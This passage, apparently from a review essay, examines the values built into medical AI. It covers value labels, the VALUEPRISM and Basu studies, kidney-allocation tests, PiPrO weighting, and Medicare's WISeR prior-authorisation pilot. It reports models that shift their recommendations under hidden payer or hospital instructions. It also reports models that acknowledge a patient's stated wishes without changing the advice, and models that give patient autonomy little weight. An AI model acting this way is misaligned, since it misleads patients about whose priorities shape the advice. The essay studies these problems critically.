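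The demonstration used one case, and GPT-4 was following instructions, so it doesn't show what GPT-4 recommends when nobody assigns it a role. It does show that a hospital or an insurer could easily change the values behind a recommendation by adding a sentence that the patient never sees. None of the three roles was the boy's, although he would be having the injections.

A model that hasn't been assigned a role still makes a default recommendation. Yu and colleagues attribute this default partly to the model's training text and partly to the people who write and rate example answers. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, but nobody asked them how to weigh a boy's height against two years of injections.

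### Labels for the values in a model

Isaac Kohane, who worked on the growth hormone example, later led the group behind *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026). The paper proposes labels that reveal the priorities built into AI tools, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools*.

In one of the paper's examples, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system set up by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends a scan to rule out rare but serious conditions. A system set up by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man cannot tell that money influenced the one he received.

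A "Values In the Model" label would have two parts. In the first, the developer would disclose whether it had trained or instructed the system to favour a particular viewpoint, such as recommending more treatment. In the second, testers would run the system on a library of difficult cases that patients, doctors, insurers and others had answered, and report how often it agreed with the majority of each group. The label would treat decisions about money and resources separately from decisions about what is best for one patient.

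Testers could produce a label for the surgery case by varying the risk of the operation. Suppose a model recommends surgery when 30 patients in 100 die from it, but medical care when 40 die and ten fewer recover. If the model is maximising expected utility, the first answer implies that u, the value it gives to dependent survival, is below 0.615, and the second implies that u is above about 0.46. A patient who values dependent survival at 0.9 would then know that the model's ranking is not based on values like hers.

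This lets critics examine the values of systems whose designers never wrote down an objective, which is the main advantage of stating one. But a label only warns the patient, whereas McDougall's value-flexible AI would also adjust to her wishes, which may differ from those of most patients. Developers may also train later models on the test cases, which would make good results less informative. Since an instruction can change a model's values, testers would have to examine the finished product an insurer uses, not just the model inside it.

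Values may also differ between countries. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes Kohane's Human Values Project, which aims to compare models' answers with local decisions in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

### Estimating values from a model's choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test with 50 invented cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. The values are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). In one case, the choice is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Doing so promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates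 autonomy and justice.

Each recommendation gets a score of +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two recommendations' scores on a value is Δ. If p is the probability of choosing the first recommendation, the method assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where each w is the weight that the decision-maker gives to one value. Suppose discharge scores 0 on everything, and a doctor's weights are 0.8 for autonomy, 0.3 for beneficence, 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice. The right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.4, so the doctor would keep the patient in hospital about 40% of the time. VALUEPRISM works backwards, finding the weights that best explain the choices in all 50 cases.

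Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula that exaggerates differences. The doctor in the example gives autonomy 57% of the total weight, but its share is 76%. The researchers chose the formula because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers, so the shares are more useful for comparing people and models than as literal amounts.

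The researchers gave each of the 50 cases to 12 language models ten times and to 25 American doctors once. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same recommendation. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. Their responses usually discussed values on both sides before recommending an option. When the researchers stopped requiring a choice, about 99% of responses still recommended one option.

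A doctor asked the same question ten times might also repeat the answer, so a model's consistency is not a fault in itself. Varying the model's answers at random to copy the disagreement among doctors would not help patients, who gain only if the answer varies with what they want.

Chandak and colleagues worry more about scale. A patient with an opinionated doctor can ask another doctor, but a hospital that adopts one model gives every patient the same set of priorities. They found no evidence that the 12 models differed from one another less than the doctors did, so a second model could in principle offer a second opinion, but most patients will only see the one their hospital or phone provides.

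Eight of the models had priorities within the range of 95% of the doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6–13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. Every case stated what the patient or surrogate wanted, so these models had that information. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, paid for part of the study.

The estimates depend on how people score the recommendations, and doctors disagreed about that too. Eight doctors scored the cases again without seeing the original scores, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved, rather than whether a recommendation promoted or violated it. With the new scores, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the doctors, so that finding is more reliable than any one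 model's share for autonomy.

The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified for people also applies to models. A model that overestimates the risk of suicide would keep more psychiatric patients in hospital than one that estimates it accurately, even if both had the same values, and VALUEPRISM would attribute the difference to values.

VALUEPRISM is good evidence for decision analysts' claim that an adviser without a stated objective still acts on some weighting of outcomes. It can't show which weighting is right. It compares models with doctors recruited mainly through academic hospitals and, unlike a patient preference predictor, doesn't try to estimate what a patient wants.

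### What happens when a patient states a preference

Sanjay Basu's *The Value Sensitivity Gap* tested whether models change their advice when given a patient's preferences. It used two cases adapted from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a drug problem. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preferences and 12 with a statement for or against something, such as taking risks or putting quality of life before length of life.

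Four models answered every version once, giving 104 answers. Each model also rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), so the largest possible shift is 4 points.

| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the largest possible | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
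| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, whether or not the rating changed. A patient who reads "given your wish to avoid side effects" therefore has little reason to think her wish changed the advice.

The paper also describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the possible range, but on its own index they averaged 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 4, or 13% to 27%.

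Even the correct figures are hard to interpret, because they come from only two cases and nobody checked whether a recommendation that a model rated 3 was more aggressive than one it rated 2. A small shift may also be appropriate. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they think of natural remedies, and a patient in the surgery case whose u is 0.3 should get the same advice as one whose u is 0.5. A better test would use cases with a known threshold and check whether the recommendation reverses when a patient's statements put her on the other side of it.

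The choice of model could affect the advice more than the patient's stated preference does. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 3.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 2.0. If GPT-5.2 moved by its average amount towards gentler treatment, its rating would fall only to about 2.9. Its default was also one point higher for the heart case than for the cancer case, so Basu suggests that value labels should cover each area of medicine separately.

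Basu tested six instructions meant to make GPT-5.2 take more account of preferences, using only the heart case. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift. The share of shifts in the expected direction rose from 50% to 62.5% both when it was told to score each treatment against several criteria and when it was told to state its default values before and after reading the preferences. None of the differences was statistically significant.

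The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary chatbots make poor use of what patients tell them, but it isn't evidence against programs designed to learn a patient's utilities, such as the one by Chajewska and colleagues. Because the experiment supplied the preferences, it also couldn't show whether the models would have asked for them.

### Choosing between two patients

Dickerson and colleagues' *Who Gets the Kidney?*, mentioned earlier, also compared models' own choices with people's, using 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from each model reported.

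The researchers then tested the models on the eight types of patient that Freedman and colleagues had shown to 289 people. All the models agreed with the public about which two types should come first and which two last. But many gave more weight to drinking than to age, while the public gave more weight to age. Even so, Freedman and colleagues' scores imply that only about 60% of the public's choices would favour a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old light drinker, so models that chose the older patient agreed with a large minority.

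Some models also followed a single feature regardless of the patients' other features. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put youth first but made trade-offs, and might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health problem.

When flipping a coin was added as an option, people chose it in all kinds of cases and the models hardly ever did. Further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people helped only partly. The best retrained model predicted 77% of the same people's later choices, up from 58%, about as good as a simple decision tree. The retrained models also began to choose the coin, but usually in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They failed to predict more than three quarters of the cases in which the person chose the coin.

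The retrained models had learned to imitate hesitation but not to predict when it occurs, so a hospital could not rely on them to detect that a patient finds two treatments on a par. The comparison with the public also cannot show who should get a kidney, since a majority can be wrong.

### How far models agree with each other

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues audited five models by asking each of them the same 60 yes-or-no ethical questions three times. Twenty questions were about clinical practice, and the rest covered technology, research and public health.

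Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Models that answered at random, with the same overall share of yeses, would have agreed about 53% of the time. The audit's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were not unanimous on 27 of the 59 questions that all five answered.

Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small, old model. It answered yes only 17% of the time, compared with 39–44% for the others, and gave the minority answer in 13 of the 19 questions that split the models four to one. The differences in how often the other four answered yes were not statistically significant, but these models may still have acted on different values. The researchers compared the models' reasons for seven questions to which all five had answered no, and the main reasons differed materially in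 two of them.

The questions had no correct answers, so the audit can't show which models gave good advice. They were also short, with a median length of 18 words, and the panel that wrote them included no trained ethicist. The high agreement doesn't contradict VALUEPRISM, whose designers looked for cases with a real conflict of values, whereas Mitsuyama and colleagues rated 17 of their 60 questions as easy.

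Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the figures describe the versions tested rather than what a patient would get today. There are newer versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5; Google's Gemini 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3 Pro; and Grok 4, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama 3 models. The newer versions may be better or worse at respecting what patients want, and only repeating the tests would show which.

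### Learning how much weight each group gets

Patients and doctors can want different things from the same drug. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which both groups ranked six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients ranked how they would take the drug, and how often, just below avoiding liver damage, while doctors ranked those two features last.

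Templin and colleagues' program, PiPrO, combines the two groups' views with a single number, α:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × doctors' score

If α is 1, only the community counts, and if it is 0, only the doctors do. The program learns α from feedback instead of having a designer choose it. Like adding up utilities, weighting the scores this way avoids Arrow's theorem but assumes the two groups' scores are on the same scale.

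In a test of PiPrO on 10,000 simulated cases, each case had a true outcome, such as whether a patient would take a medicine as prescribed. Simulated community members gave feedback on every case, but some of it was wrong at random. Simulated doctors commented on only a few cases and tended to say that patients would take the medicine. α moved towards the doctors' feedback as the community's became less reliable, and towards the community's as the doctors became more biased.

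When only one group was unreliable, α tended to go almost to 0 or 1, even though values between about 0.4 and 0.6 predicted the outcome most accurately. This happened because PiPrO was learning to match the feedback rather than the outcome.

This method has a more basic problem when applied to values. Feedback about whether a patient takes a medicine can be mistaken, because that is a matter of fact. But if patients mind daily injections more than doctors do, neither group is mistaken, and a group's consistency is no measure of how much its interests should count. In the case of the father, his daughter and the payer, an insurer that applies the same rule to every case would look more reliable than a frightened family, so a program that rewarded reliability would give the insurer more weight. PiPrO shows that a program can learn a weight for each group, but somebody still has to decide what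 the weight should depend on.

### A system run for a payer

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began using AI in January 2026 to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. The trial is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that the trial covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, in six states. A different private company handles the requests in each state. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment, which is known as prior authorisation. If they don't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

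WISeR checks whether a treatment that a doctor has already recommended meets Medicare's existing rules. It does not recommend treatments itself, but a refusal may mean that a patient who can't pay goes without the treatment.

Taxpayers had good reason to want some check on Medicare spending. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and that the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. WISeR exempts emergency treatment and requires a licensed clinician to support any recommendation not to pay.

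The companies' payments also give them an incentive to deny claims. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). CMS can reduce those payments when decisions are inaccurate or late, and can end a company's contract. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from a newsletter that campaigns against the trial, says that companies keep up to 25% of the savings. According to the newsletter, CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

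Suppose a company keeps 20% of the savings and receives a doubtful request for a $1,000 injection. Denying it earns the company $200. If the company loses $500 whenever CMS finds that a denial was wrong, denying the request is profitable on average as long as the chance of such a finding is below 40%. The patient's pain affects this calculation only by making the denial easier to fault. These figures are invented, and the real penalties depend on performance across many requests. But a company that followed its financial interest would care about accuracy only as far as CMS checks it.

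The first results, which cover six months, appeared in a letter to the Journal of the American Medical Association, where Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. Neprash said that nobody can yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

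The fall doesn't show what AI contributed either, because requiring approval would probably have discouraged some treatment even if people had read every request. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites an estimate that reviewers in Texas approved only 62% of requests at the first attempt. Private Medicare plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, though that figure is not limited to first attempts. The medical director of the Texas company expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what documents to send, so some refusals may be due to missing paperwork rather than the patient's need.

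Even a patient who gets approval can lose time. CBS News describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma farmer who used to drive two and a half hours each way for a quarterly injection. Under WISeR he made the trip twice for one injection, spending ten hours on the road, and his clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form.

WISeR is a real test of leaving decisions about money to a public body, and it meets Daniels and Sabin's conditions only in part. Medicare's coverage rules are public, but the newsletter says that CMS has refused to publish the companies' contracts. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics complain doctors can't see how the companies' software evaluates a claim. There is some enforcement, since within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems,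 according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained after suing.

Appeals are the weakest part. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that a doctor whose request fails can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A clinic that can't risk going unpaid won't perform the service, so no one can appeal.
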